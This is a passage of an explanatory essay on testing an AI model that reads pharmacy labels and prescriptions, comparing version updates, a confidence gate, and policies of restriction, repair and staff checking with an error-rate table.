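Test results apply to the version tested. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. If the pharmacy's supplier updates the model every month and each version needs 3,000 clean tests, the pharmacy must photograph and grade 36,000 labels a year.

With the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the pharmacy could use the old version's results to inform the prior, so the new version would need fewer tests. But this assumes that the update didn't break anything, which is what the pharmacy is trying to find out. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests. For example, staff could type in 20 random labels a day and compare them with the model's readings.

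*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) shows why the whole system, not just the model, needs retesting. The developers of a phone app that reads prescriptions replaced its two small language models with a vision-language model in November 2026, then ran the new version on the same photographs as before. It read handwriting much better. But most of the improvement came from a change in how the app rotated and cropped the images, which lowered the share of wrong characters by about 37 percentage points. Someone who had compared only the old and new models would have credited the new one with too much of the improvement.

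The developers also report the new version's dosing errors with and without a gate that holds some results back. Without the gate, the app got the dose wrong for 6 of the 72 medicines it matched to the right entry. With the gate, it got 3 of 51 wrong, so the gate held back 3 wrong doses and 18 right ones. These numbers are too small to show whether the gate makes the remaining doses more reliable. A pharmacy with a similar filter should recount the right and wrong doses the filter holds back after an update, because a better model may get more of the held-back labels right.

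Testing both versions of the app on the same photographs makes the comparison fair, since neither gets easier ones. But the developers had already studied the old version's errors on those photographs, so the new version may do worse on photographs they haven't seen. They would need a fresh random sample of photographs to estimate the new version's error rate in use.

### Three decisions for one pharmacy

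To choose a policy, the pharmacy also needs to know how often its staff make mistakes. Suppose they type in 1% of printed labels and 4% of handwritten ones incorrectly, and notice 80% of the model's errors when they compare its readings with the photographs. The table shows how many wrong entries would remain in every 1,000.

| Policy | Wrong entries |
|---|---|
| Staff type in every label | 11.5 |
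| The model reads every label | 28.5 |
| The model reads every label after a repair that halves its errors on handwriting | 18.5 |
| The model reads printed labels and staff type in handwritten ones, but one in ten slips through | 12.3 |
| The model reads every label and staff check each reading | 5.7 |
| Staff type in handwritten labels and check the model's readings of the rest | 3.9 |

Advocates of restriction would not let the model read handwriting. This limit is practical because staff can easily recognise handwriting, unlike a needle three pixels wide. It would prevent more than half of the model's errors. The pharmacy would still have slightly more wrong entries than it has now, but it would save time on typing. If the pharmacy requires fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000 labels, it might also have to exclude bottles, depending on how many of the misreadings are dangerous.

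Advocates of repair would send the supplier photographs of the handwritten labels. Halving the errors would be progress, but lifting the limit would make sense only once the model misread fewer than 4% of handwritten labels, the rate for staff. The pharmacy could show this by testing the model on 75 random handwritten labels without a mistake, far fewer than the 3,000 tests needed for its other claim. Somil and colleagues' results suggest that reaching this rate may take a while, since the four models scored only 47% to 58% on the medicines in handwritten prescriptions. Those scores probably understate how well the models would read a label, because they count near misses as wrong and include ingredients that the models had to supply from memory.

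Advocates of checking want staff to compare every reading with the photograph. In the table this prevents more errors than the restriction does, and it would also catch some errors that nobody has tested for. Selective answering would take less time, because the model would leave uncertain readings blank and staff would check only those. But on the prescriptions, GPT-5.6 left 22% of the hard-to-read fields and 11% of the clear ones blank, and it still did noticeably worse on the hard fields it answered. If it behaved the same way with labels, staff would never check many of the misread ones.

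Combining the restriction with checks gives the best result in the table, but that result depends on staff still noticing 80% of the errors. Once they set the handwritten labels aside, only about one reading in 90 is wrong, and people who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them. The pharmacy can measure the share they catch by adding a few deliberate errors to the readings, then correcting any that staff miss before anyone relies on them.
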